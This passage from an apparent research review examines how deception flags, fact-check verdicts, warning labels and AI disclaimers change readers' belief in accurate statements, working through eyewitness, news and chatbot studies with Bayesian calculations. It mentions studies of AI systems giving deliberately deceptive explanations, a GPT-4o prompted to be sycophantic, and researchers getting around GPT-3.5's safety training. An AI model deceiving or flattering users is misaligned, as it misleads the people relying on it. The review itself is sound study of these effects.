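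Measuring erosion requires a base rate, but researchers seldom know it precisely. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deepfake attacks, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. But if researchers know only that between 0.5% and 20% of answers are false, the warranted belief in a flagged answer lies between 17% and 91%, and they can't tell whether a reader who ends at 49% has overreacted or not reacted enough.

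Most users won't know the detector's error rates either. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that the detector is the one in the example or a useless one that flags 40% of answers at random. Averaging the two, she expects it to flag 60% of false answers and 22% of accurate ones, so her belief should fall only from 95% to about 87%. This is higher than the detector's actual error rates justify, so there is no erosion. Another user might assume that a company wouldn't display such a label unless it was right nine times in ten. Her belief falls to 10%, which is 39 points below the warranted level.

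The second user's loss of belief counts as erosion even though she reasoned correctly from a plausible assumption, because erosion is measured using the detector's true error rates. If it were measured against what she could reasonably have known, a company could label a poor detector as reliable and destroy a great deal of true belief without causing any erosion, because its users had good reason to trust the label. Erosion in this sense is a measure of damage to accurate belief, and it leaves open whether the reader or the designer is at fault.

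It is harder to say how far a deception flag should lower belief when the reader takes it as a sign of inaccuracy. Honesty and accuracy do not always go together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

How far a flag should lower belief in the dose depends on how often it appears on inaccurate answers and how often it appears on accurate ones, whatever the detector's designers meant it to detect. Suppose that of 10,000 answers, 500 are inaccurate, 200 are deceptive, and 150 are both. The detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 4% of honest ones, whether or not they are accurate.

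| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and inaccurate | 150 | 120 |
| Deceptive but accurate | 50 | 40 |
| Honest but inaccurate | 350 | 14 |
| Honest and accurate | 9,450 | 378 |

Of the 552 flagged answers, 134 (about 24%) are inaccurate, so the woman's belief in the dose should fall from 95% to about 76%. If she reads the label as an accuracy flag with the same error rates, her belief will fall to 49%, and 27 points of that loss are erosion. Her belief that the chatbot answered honestly should fall further than her belief in the dose, from 98% to 71%, because the detector was built to check honesty.

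Real detectors may not separate deception from error as neatly as the table does. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral language model gave when it judged whether texts were deceptive. When it wrongly called a truthful text deceptive, the most common reason was that the text seemed to misrepresent facts or science. A detector like this is partly a fact checker, so its flags may justify more doubt about accuracy than the table suggests, provided it checks facts reliably. If it doesn't, it will tend to flag true statements that it mistakes for false ones.

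Accuracy flags can be ambiguous too. Kim and colleagues found that reference checkers rank differently depending on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a hallucination, and that scientific conferences have not agreed on whether it should. A reader who sees "hallucinated citation" and concludes that the paper doesn't exist may be wrong even when the checker worked as intended. If the paper exists but the citation gives the wrong year, the flag is a reason to doubt the year but very little reason to doubt the paper.

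## What does a wrong flag do to the accurate statement it marks?

The oldest evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. People who see an event and then read a description of it containing false details often report seeing those details. A warning about the description reduces these errors, and in 2007 a group of psychologists tested whether it also makes people worse at recognizing the accurate details. In three experiments, participants witnessed an event and later read a description of it. Some then received a warning about the description, and everyone took a recognition test on the original event. Warned participants recognized fewer of the accurately described details than unwarned participants did. The psychologists called this the tainted truth effect.

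All three experiments found the effect for peripheral details but not for central ones, probably because people remember central details for themselves. Someone who saw a theft doesn't need a narrative to know that a wallet was stolen, but she may be unsure about the color of the thief's bag, and once she distrusts the narrative she can't rely on it for that detail. Likewise, the pharmacist already knows the 4-gram limit and doesn't have to rely on a statement of it, but the woman with the headache does.

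The effect persisted when the psychologists worded the warning as an instruction to work out where each memory came from, and when they made the narrative easier to recall. If the warning had only made true details harder to retrieve, easier recall should have weakened the effect. The psychologists concluded that warned people check anything connected with a suspect source more strictly.

Warnings don't always lower acceptance of accurate statements. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 298 Polish speakers saw four videos of surveillance missions and then another agent's account of the first mission. Some then read a warning that such reports can contain mistakes. For the two details that the account repeated accurately, unwarned participants averaged 1.49 correct answers on the recognition test, and warned participants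 averaged 1.44. This difference was not significant in the main analysis, though a second statistical model gave partial support for an effect. The warning did reduce acceptance of false details that had appeared in none of the videos, from an average of 0.49 to 0.31 out of 2.

### A false warning about a news article

*The indirectly generated tainted truth effect* (Szpitalak, 2017) uses the term more narrowly, for the loss of accuracy when someone warns people about misinformation that isn't there. Political scientists tested this case with 434 American adults, who watched four minutes of speeches from the House of Representatives and then read a news article about them. Each person read one of three versions: a vague one, a detailed and accurate one, or a detailed one with 11 of its 20 facts changed. Some readers then saw a warning that part of the article was inaccurate.

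Unwarned readers of the vague article answered about 59% of the questions about the speeches correctly. Unwarned readers of the accurate article scored 16 points higher on one set of questions and 17 points higher on the other. Adding a false warning to the accurate article lowered scores by 5 points on the first set and 8 on the second, but only the 8-point drop was statistically significant. Warned readers of the accurate article also chose "none of the answers are correct" for 15% of questions, compared with 7% for unwarned readers.

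When the article did contain errors, the warning reduced how often readers chose false details from 33% to 25%. Correct answers rose only from 46% to 52%, just short of statistical significance. Readers rated the article as less credible after a warning, whether or not the warning was true, but their rating of the video didn't change.

These warnings covered a whole source, while a deception flag marks a single statement. The participants had also seen the event themselves. The woman with the headache has no memory of the right dose to rely on, so a wrong flag could harm her more.

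Specific warnings may also be more powerful than vague ones. Higham et al. (2017), in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Monitoring*, found that warnings were particularly effective when they highlighted the questions affected by misinformation, and that they sometimes improved memory for the truth. Those warnings identified real misinformation. If a specific warning wrongly marked an accurate statement and was equally persuasive, it would presumably do more damage than a vague one.

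### Chatbots as fact-checkers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested verdicts on single claims in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 real political headlines was likely to be true, then sorted its replies into three groups.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
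| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans and asked some whether they believed a set of headlines and others whether they would share them. In the belief group, 241 people saw only the headlines and 247 also saw ChatGPT's reply under each one. Four of the replies were false alarms that called a true headline false. Belief in those four headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw the replies (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19 points).

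The replies didn't compensate by improving discernment, which fell by 4.5 points, though that could easily be chance. Part of the drop came from a 9-point rise in belief in the two false headlines that got an uncertain reply from ChatGPT. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. But they gave a clear and correct verdict every time, while ChatGPT gave one for only 21 of the 40 headlines. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of correct verdicts than of whether people prefer human fact-checkers.

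Other participants could choose whether to open each reply. In the belief group, those who opened the replies to the four mislabelled headlines believed those headlines about 17 points less often than those who didn't. In the sharing group, those who opened the replies were 29 points more willing to share the headlines. Neither gap shows what the replies caused, because participants chose which ones to open, and people who like to click may also like to share.

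ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and it had no web access in this study. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test using GPT-5.1 with live web search. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and another on right-leaning ones. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again.

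The newer chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5. But when they wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by 0.96 points in the first experiment and 1.02 in the second. Correctly calling a false headline false lowered trust less, by 0.78 and 0.85 points. Participants already trusted the false headlines less, so their trust had less room to fall.

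A better model therefore made fewer mistakes, but people still followed those it made. The size of the effect is less certain than in the DeVerna experiment, because He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after the chat and had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. The chatbots may also have made most of their mistakes on headlines with confusing or conflicting coverage, and the evidence they showed for those headlines could have raised doubts by itself.

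### Accusing people of lying

In both of those studies, the AI fact-checked a claim made by a news outlet. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a deception flag, because its algorithm judged whether someone was lying. The researchers asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a language model to tell the two apart. The detector was weak: it caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the truthful statements as lies.

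Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. Judges earned £0.50 for a correct decision. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that the author would be sure of a bonus only if the judge didn't accuse them. Without the algorithm, judges accused 19% of authors. When all judges saw the algorithm's prediction, they accused 30%. In a third group, where judges could buy the prediction for £0.05, they accused 32%.

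These totals don't show how many of the accused were honest, but that number can be calculated from the published accuracy rates. Each group of judges saw 255 true statements and 255 false ones.

| | No algorithm | Everyone sees the prediction | Prediction for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements judged to be lies | 40 | 94 | 83 |
| True statements judged to be lies | 58 | 61 | 79 |

Showing everyone the algorithm's prediction more than doubled the number of lies that judges caught and barely changed the number of honest authors they accused, even though the algorithm wrongly flagged nearly half of the honest statements. Judges accused 40% of the authors whose statements the algorithm called lies and 13% of those whose statements it called truthful. Seeing the prediction probably made judges much more likely to accuse honest authors who were wrongly flagged and less likely to accuse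 those who weren't, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Under Bayes' rule, belief can likewise fall sharply for some accurate statements and rise for others.

The balance was worse when judges had to buy the prediction. Only 31% bought it, but they accused 85% of the authors whose statements the algorithm classified as lies. The number of honest authors who were accused rose from 58 to 79. Buyers were not simply more suspicious people. In a fourth group, judges could ask for a prediction but never received one. Those who asked accused 28% of authors, not significantly more than the 21% accused by those who didn't ask.

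von Schenk and colleagues argue that people normally hesitate to accuse others because a false accusation harms both sides, and that an algorithm may make accusers feel less responsible. Nobody loses a bonus when a user doubts a chatbot. People may therefore follow flags on AI answers more readily than most of these judges did, although the experiment can't show this.

### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

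The judges saw only the words "true statement" or "false statement". If a detector also gave a reason, such as "this dose exceeds the limit in the official guidance", the reason might help readers when the flag is right and mislead them further when it is wrong.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI verdict, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

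A wrong verdict with a reason lowered belief in true headlines and raised belief in false ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. The deceptive reasons were also more persuasive than the honest ones. Neither scoring well on a test of reflective thinking nor having little trust in AI reliably protected participants. Their main protection was that they found a reason less credible when it didn't logically support the verdict.

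One of the paper's examples is mislabelled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives "painted bright orange" as the deceptive explanation, but flight recorders are orange. One wrong trivia item doesn't overturn a result about news headlines, but other items may also be mislabelled. Danry and colleagues also filtered GPT-3's output and kept only suitable explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of well-chosen explanations rather than those an average detector would write.

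### Discounting, overcorrection and deference

Readers may believe a wrongly flagged statement less because they trust its source less, which is called source discounting. The drop in the news article's credibility after a false warning fits this explanation. A label can also lower credibility without alleging any error. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science texts with and without a label disclosing the use of AI, and the label made correct information seem less credible.

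Overcorrection happens when people try to remove the influence of a suspect source and remove too much. Smołka and Rubínová describe it as a reaction against any information the source mentioned or could have mentioned. This would explain why memory for peripheral details got worse in the 2007 experiments, since people can't easily tell whether a faint memory comes from the event or the narrative. But the correction was only partial in the news experiment. If warned readers had discarded everything they learned from the accurate article, their scores would have returned to about 59%, but they stayed at 68% to 70%.

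The remaining explanation is that the reader defers to the detector's verdict because she assumes it is more accurate than she is. Horne (2025), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared warning labels from different sources and found that those from AI were modestly more effective. Among people with little trust in news organizations, AI labels worked significantly better than all the others, but they had no advantage among people whose trust was high.

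The clearest evidence for deference is that verdicts can also raise trust. When the chatbots in the He experiments wrongly called a false headline true, trust in it rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. Source discounting and overcorrection can only lower trust, so neither can explain this rise. Similarly, judges in the lie-detection experiment accused fewer authors of lying than usual when the algorithm predicted that a statement was true. Deference is therefore the best-supported explanation for the effect of verdicts on single statements. It explains the eyewitness results less easily, because those warnings gave no verdict on any particular detail.

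The word "deference" may make people sound more passive than they were. The GPT-5.1 chatbots cited news articles and answered follow-up questions, and participants in the Danry experiment paid some attention to whether the reason given supported the verdict. Some people may have been persuaded by the argument rather than by the AI's authority.

A cleaner test would be to flag one of a chatbot's answers and then show readers the same claim in another source, such as a medical leaflet. If readers had discounted the chatbot, they should believe the claim again when they read it in the leaflet. If they had deferred to the detector, they should keep doubting the claim wherever they read it.

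### Did people lose more belief than the flag warranted?

Each of these falls in belief is erosion only if it is larger than the detector's error rates justify. In the DeVerna data, ChatGPT 3.5 was right 18 of the 22 times it called a headline false, or 82% of the time. It gave that verdict on 90% of false headlines and 20% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%, but it counts every "unsure" as a mistake.

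A reader who thought a headline was 60% likely to be true should therefore have lowered that estimate to 25% after seeing a "false" verdict. For any starting belief between about 18% and 95%, the warranted drop is larger than the 12.75 points that DeVerna and colleagues measured. By this standard, participants reacted too little to the wrong verdicts, and there was no erosion.

The comparison is rough because the experiment recorded how many people answered "yes", not how confident each person was, and 40 headlines are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. The result also depends on half of the headlines being false. In a news feed where only 5% were false, a flag should lower a reader's confidence that a headline is true from 95% to 81%, so a loss of about 13 points would be roughly right.

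| Experiment | Effect of a "false" or "lie" verdict | Share of these verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Belief in mislabelled true headlines down 12.75 points | 82% |
| He and colleagues | Trust in mislabelled true headlines down about 1 point on a five-point scale | At least about 80% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, prediction shown to everyone | 40% of flagged authors accused, against 19% of all authors without the algorithm | 63% |
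| Danry and colleagues | Belief in true headlines down further when a reason accompanied the wrong verdict | About 50% |

The judges in the lie-detection experiment also seem to have reacted too little. Since 63% of the "lie" predictions were right, a judge who cared only about the £0.50 should have made an accusation every time she saw one. Judges who saw predictions without asking for them did so only 40% of the time, though some were probably trying to spare the people who wrote the statements. There is no way to tell whether people in the He experiments reacted too little, because a point of trust doesn't correspond to any fixed change in probability.

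The Danry experiment comes closest to showing erosion. If the wrong verdicts fell equally on true and false statements, a "false" verdict was equally likely on true and false headlines. Its likelihood ratio was then 1, so it gave participants no reason to change their beliefs. Any resulting loss of belief in a true headline was erosion, including the extra loss caused by the reasons given for the verdict.

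Participants had no way of knowing that some of the feedback was deceptive until Danry and colleagues told them at the end, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to an AI system that seemed to be there to help. To show that people overreact to a flag they understand, researchers would have to tell them the detector's error rates and the base rate, then ask how likely they think the statement is to be true before and after the flag. None of these experiments did that.

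## Do general warnings make people doubt accurate answers?

A general warning, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window, appears under good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is 1). It can lower her belief in an accurate answer only by making her doubt the chatbot as a whole, and it gives her a reason to change her mind only if she had misjudged how often the chatbot errs.

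Most of the evidence comes from news, where researchers worried that campaigns against false stories would make people doubt true ones too.

### Warnings about news

In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested a message similar to the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had begun showing its users that spring (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2020). Participants saw either the tips or harmless instructions in the same format, then rated nine political headlines, three true and six false, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). The tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Tagging individual headlines worked better. A "Rated false" tag lowered a false headline's rating by 0.34 points, and ratings of true headlines did not fall when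 other headlines were tagged.

These participants had some reason to be suspicious, since two thirds of the headlines they saw were false. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, 2023) used only true headlines. In that study, 1,305 American adults each read an article and then rated the credibility of four headlines from 0 to 100. Those who read that misinformation was everywhere gave significantly lower ratings than those who read about the restoration of a painting. Reading a false article also lowered ratings, but when a fact-check followed it, ratings did not differ significantly from the painting group's.

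Van der Meer and colleagues interpret the result through truth-default theory, the idea that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. A warning may make them suspicious even if it is unrelated to the story that follows. But the experiment included no false headlines, so it can't show whether the warning also helped people reject falsehoods.

Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which carried one of six kinds of message, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. The table shows the American results as differences in points from a control group.

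| Message | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 (borderline) |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
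| The same coverage, adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Hoes and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce belief in facts as well as false beliefs. The results for American news coverage fit this conclusion well, but some of the others fit it less well. In Poland, news coverage lowered belief in true statements without significantly lowering belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, no message significantly affected belief in either kind of statement. Tips for spotting misinformation, the message most like Clayton's, did not significantly lower belief in true statements in any of the three countries. This doesn't prove the tips are harmless, because the two versions of each kind of message seldom differed significantly from each other.

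### More suspicion or better judgment?

When belief in true and false items falls by about the same amount, people may simply have become more willing to call any item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyze earlier experiments on games that teach players how fake news works. They found that the games mainly made players call more items false, including true ones, without improving their ability to tell the two apart. Clayton's warning seems to have had much the same effect. In the American data from Hoes and colleagues, only the two fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones. In Poland, ordinary news coverage of misinformation narrowed that gap.

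A test with many false items can make a change of criterion look like an improvement. The reader in the earlier example believed 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones before a warning, and 70% and 20% after it. On a test with three true items and six false ones, she would judge an average of 6.6 of nine correctly before the warning and 6.9 after it. With 95 true items and five false ones, her average would fall from 79.5 out of 100 to 70.5.

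Van der Meer and colleagues report that in a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, small increases in acceptance of reliable news improved people's overall information more than reductions in acceptance of misinformation did. By some estimates, misinformation makes up less than 1% of the news people read. If 10 of every 1,000 stories are false and readers believe 30% of those, a perfect remedy would prevent three false beliefs. A warning that also lowered belief in the other 990 stories by one percentage point would prevent about ten true beliefs.

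This argument is strong for news, but it depends on the base rate and on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A reader who wants to keep the expected cost of her mistakes low should call an item false only when

P(evidence | false) / P(evidence | true) > [(1 − b) / b] × [C(reject true) / C(accept false)],

where b is the base rate and C is the cost of each mistake. If 5% of answers are false and the costs are equal, the evidence must favor falsehood by 19 to 1. If accepting a wrong dose is twenty times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 0.95, and the woman with the headache should doubt an answer even when the evidence is evenly balanced. So a warning that only makes her more suspicious could still improve her decisions about medicines, while making her decisions about train times worse.

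Chatbot answers can also be false much more often than news is. When Obeso and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B hard factual questions, most of the answers it attempted were wrong. A user who trusted those answers would gain a lot from a general warning, even if it also made her doubt some of the correct ones.

Not everyone starts out too trusting, though. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that participants were slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true. The researchers caution that lessons about generative AI could further reduce belief in genuine news.

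### A warning on chatbot answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the notices that chatbots carry. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 general-knowledge questions, checked its correct answers by hand, and then had it write two false versions of each. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the sun looks white from space. It then wrote a minor hallucination, that the sun looks pale violet, and a major one, that it looks neon green and that space agencies closely guard this secret.

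Each of 419 Americans rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half of the participants saw every answer with the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
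| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers but didn't measurably change belief in accurate ones. The sample was probably not too small to detect a loss like Clayton's. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to +0.12 points for the effect on accurate answers. Clayton found a loss of 0.12 points, which was 4% of the range of her scale. An equivalent loss on this scale would be 0.16 points, which is outside the interval.

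The share of false items can't explain the difference from Clayton's result either, because it was two thirds in both experiments. A better explanation is that Nahar's participants could find the errors once they looked for them. Nahar and colleagues left out polarizing and obscure topics, and many of the hallucinations were easy to spot. Clayton's headlines were harder to judge. One of the true ones was "Trump questions why U.S. Civil War had to happen", which a suspicious reader could easily think was made up. Nahar's notice also named a kind of error to look for and appeared with every answer, while Clayton's participants saw their warning only once, before the headlines.

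The comparison group may also have been warned. Nahar and colleagues say they told participants that machines had written the texts and that some could contain hallucinations. If participants learned this before they started, both groups had received a general warning, and the experiment measured only the effect of repeating it. The first warning could already have lowered belief in genuine answers in both groups.

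The result also may not apply well to current chatbots. The answers came from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which produced the false ones on request, in a game the researchers devised to get around its safety training. Newer models make fewer errors, and many of the remaining ones are probably harder to spot than a neon-green sun. Even in this experiment, people recognized only 32% of the minor hallucinations after a warning, up from 25% without one. A wrong dose of paracetamol looks just like a right one, and if the woman can't find anything wrong with an answer, a warning doesn't help her choose which answers to doubt. Her position is then closer to that of Clayton's participants than Nahar's.

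### Less trust in the chatbot, same belief in its advice

A warning could also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first only identified the chatbot as AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also stated that this harms relationships and well-being.

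The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made it seem less objective and made people less willing to use it again. But the labels did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to apologize or put things right.

The labels could still have a modest benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the confidence intervals for the effect on how strongly people believed they were right extend to about 0.20. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that gave sound advice, so it can't show how the labels would affect belief in good answers. And people may hold on to a flattering view of themselves more firmly than to a claim about a medicine. Still, a fall in trust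 ratings after a warning is weak evidence that people believe the answers less.

Other research on chatbots suggests the same. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions that drew attention to the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-written misinformation.

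The review separates being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Of the 18 studies in its summary table, including one in which Bo and colleagues tried a disclaimer, all but two looked only at checking, reliance or both. If a warned student doubts a correct diagnosis, looks it up and then accepts it, a count of final decisions will show no effect. A user with no time to check might stop believing a correct answer.

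A disclaimer could even raise trust, if readers take it as a sign of honesty. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts with and without disclaimers, and some of their comments showed this reaction. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The idea is plausible, but the ratings don't establish it, because the paper doesn't report whether trust in the AI texts was higher with a disclaimer than without one. Participants' own reports of what influenced them don't help much, because they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on a five-point scale when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. If the effect is real, it would probably raise belief in accurate and inaccurate answers alike, since both carry the same notice.

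### Labels that name AI as the author

The label "AI-generated" identifies the source of a text without implying that the text is false. How far it should change a reader's belief depends on who she would otherwise have thought wrote the text. Learning that a chatbot wrote an article may be a good reason for doubt if she had assumed it was by a careful journalist, but she learns nothing new from the label if she already knew she was talking to a chatbot. This probably explains why the plainest banner in the sycophancy experiment, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

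Authorship labels do lower belief in news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested one in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults. They were recruited from randomly selected addresses, whereas most samples in this field are made up of online volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Relative to the scale, this is about as large as the effect of Clayton's warning on true headlines, although the label did not mention errors.

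People who saw the label doubted the article more than people who didn't, but they were no more worried about misinformation in online news and supported the policy just as much. They were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy.

Part of the loss of belief may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Half of the participants read a short, neutral explanation of it before the article, and the estimates imply that the label lowered belief by about 0.08 points among them, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Just over half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Far more people know about it now, so the same label might have a smaller effect today.

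The wording of a label also affects how credible people find a message. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But a loss of credibility doesn't always make a text less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies changed people's views just as much with an AI label as with one naming a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

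Wang's experiment had no false article for comparison, but Lin and Zhang showed Chinese participants four accurate and four misleading science posts about health and food, some with a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of misleading ones, so people became worse at telling the two apart. A general rise in suspicion alone would not explain this, because it would have lowered the credibility of misleading posts too.

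According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, the researchers suggest that readers take machine authorship as a sign of objectivity. This could explain why the misleading posts gained credibility, but it doesn't by itself explain why the accurate ones lost it. The researchers suggest that this happened because accurate science often depends on nuance and context, which readers may not trust a machine to provide.

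A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had used a pilot test to choose accurate posts that people found credible and misleading posts that people found doubtful, so less certain readers would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale from both ends. A reader who would have dismissed a rumor about carcinogenic food, for example, might reconsider if she is no longer sure what kind of source it came from. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing accurate posts that sound unlikely. These posts should gain credibility if the notice makes readers less certain, but lose it if readers don't trust machines to handle nuanced science.

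### When doubt spreads

General warnings seem most likely to harm belief in accurate answers when readers can't judge the answers for themselves. The eyewitness experiments showed the same pattern: warned people lost accurate peripheral details but kept the central ones. For chatbots, however, the evidence comes from comparing experiments that used different participants and warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the answers to see whether people become more careful where errors are more likely. A direct test would put the same warning under easy and obscure questions and measure belief in the correct answers to both.

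The effect of a warning probably also depends on how common it implies errors are. A notice that errors are possible is compatible with one error in a thousand answers, whereas an article saying that misinformation is everywhere suggests far more. Studies conflict on whether it helps to tell people that the problem is rare. Van der Meer and colleagues told one group that people encounter relatively little misinformation and shouldn't lose trust in all news. This group found the true headlines more credible than the group that read the warning did, and about as credible as the painting group did. But when Hoes and colleagues added similar reassurance to news coverage of misinformation, belief in true statements fell as much as it did without the reassurance. Their reassurance gave no figures, and more than a third of the American participants failed a question checking whether they had taken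 it in. A statement such as "about 2 in 100 answers to questions like this contain an error" would be easier to use, provided it was true.

Tagging individual items may also limit the loss of trust in accurate ones. In Clayton's experiment, the general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points when no headline carried a tag. When some of the false headlines were tagged "Rated false", the drop disappeared. Warned readers who see a few stories marked as false may conclude that the warning was about those, and doubt the rest less. With the vaguer tag "Disputed", the recovery was smaller and could have been due to chance.

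The doubt may not last long. Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, and by then the lower belief in both false and true statements had disappeared. Those participants had seen just two posts, on one occasion. A chatbot's notice stays on the screen every day, which could renew the doubt or teach people to stop reading the notice. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which.

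## Does a missing flag make an answer more believable?

Warnings can make readers doubt accurate answers that aren't flagged, but flags can also make unflagged answers more believable. How large this implied truth effect should be depends on what readers can infer from a missing flag.

### Unchecked or approved

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied the problem in news, where fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post. Readers can't tell whether an untagged headline passed a check or was never checked.

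In their model, a reader applies Bayes' rule to three beliefs: how likely the headline is to be true before she looks for a tag (p), how likely it is that fact-checkers have checked it (k), and how often they get a headline wrong when they do check (e). Fact-checkers tag whatever they judge to be false and leave everything else alone. A true headline gets a tag only if they check it and make a mistake, so it stays untagged with probability 1 − ke. A false one stays untagged with probability 1 − k(1 − e). The reader's belief in an untagged headline should therefore be

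P(true | no tag) = p(1 − ke) / [p(1 − ke) + (1 − p)(1 − k(1 − e))].

This is higher than p as long as fact-checkers check something and are right more often than wrong. The size of the increase depends mostly on k. The table uses a starting belief of 50% and an error rate of 5%.

| Chance that fact-checkers checked the headline | Belief if tagged | Belief if untagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 52% |
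| 50% | 5% | 65% |
| 100% | 5% | 95% |

A tag is equally strong evidence in every row because it can appear only after a check. A missing tag is very weak evidence when fact-checkers cover a tenth of the news, but it is as strong as a tag when they cover all of it.

In the model, one remedy is for fact-checkers to also mark the headlines they find to be true. A headline with no mark is then one that nobody has checked, and belief in it should stay at 50%. This assumes that fact-checkers choose headlines without regard to how likely they are to be true. If they start with the most suspicious stories, an unchecked story is a little more likely than average to be true.

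### Small gains for untagged headlines

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues had 5,271 Americans rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines.

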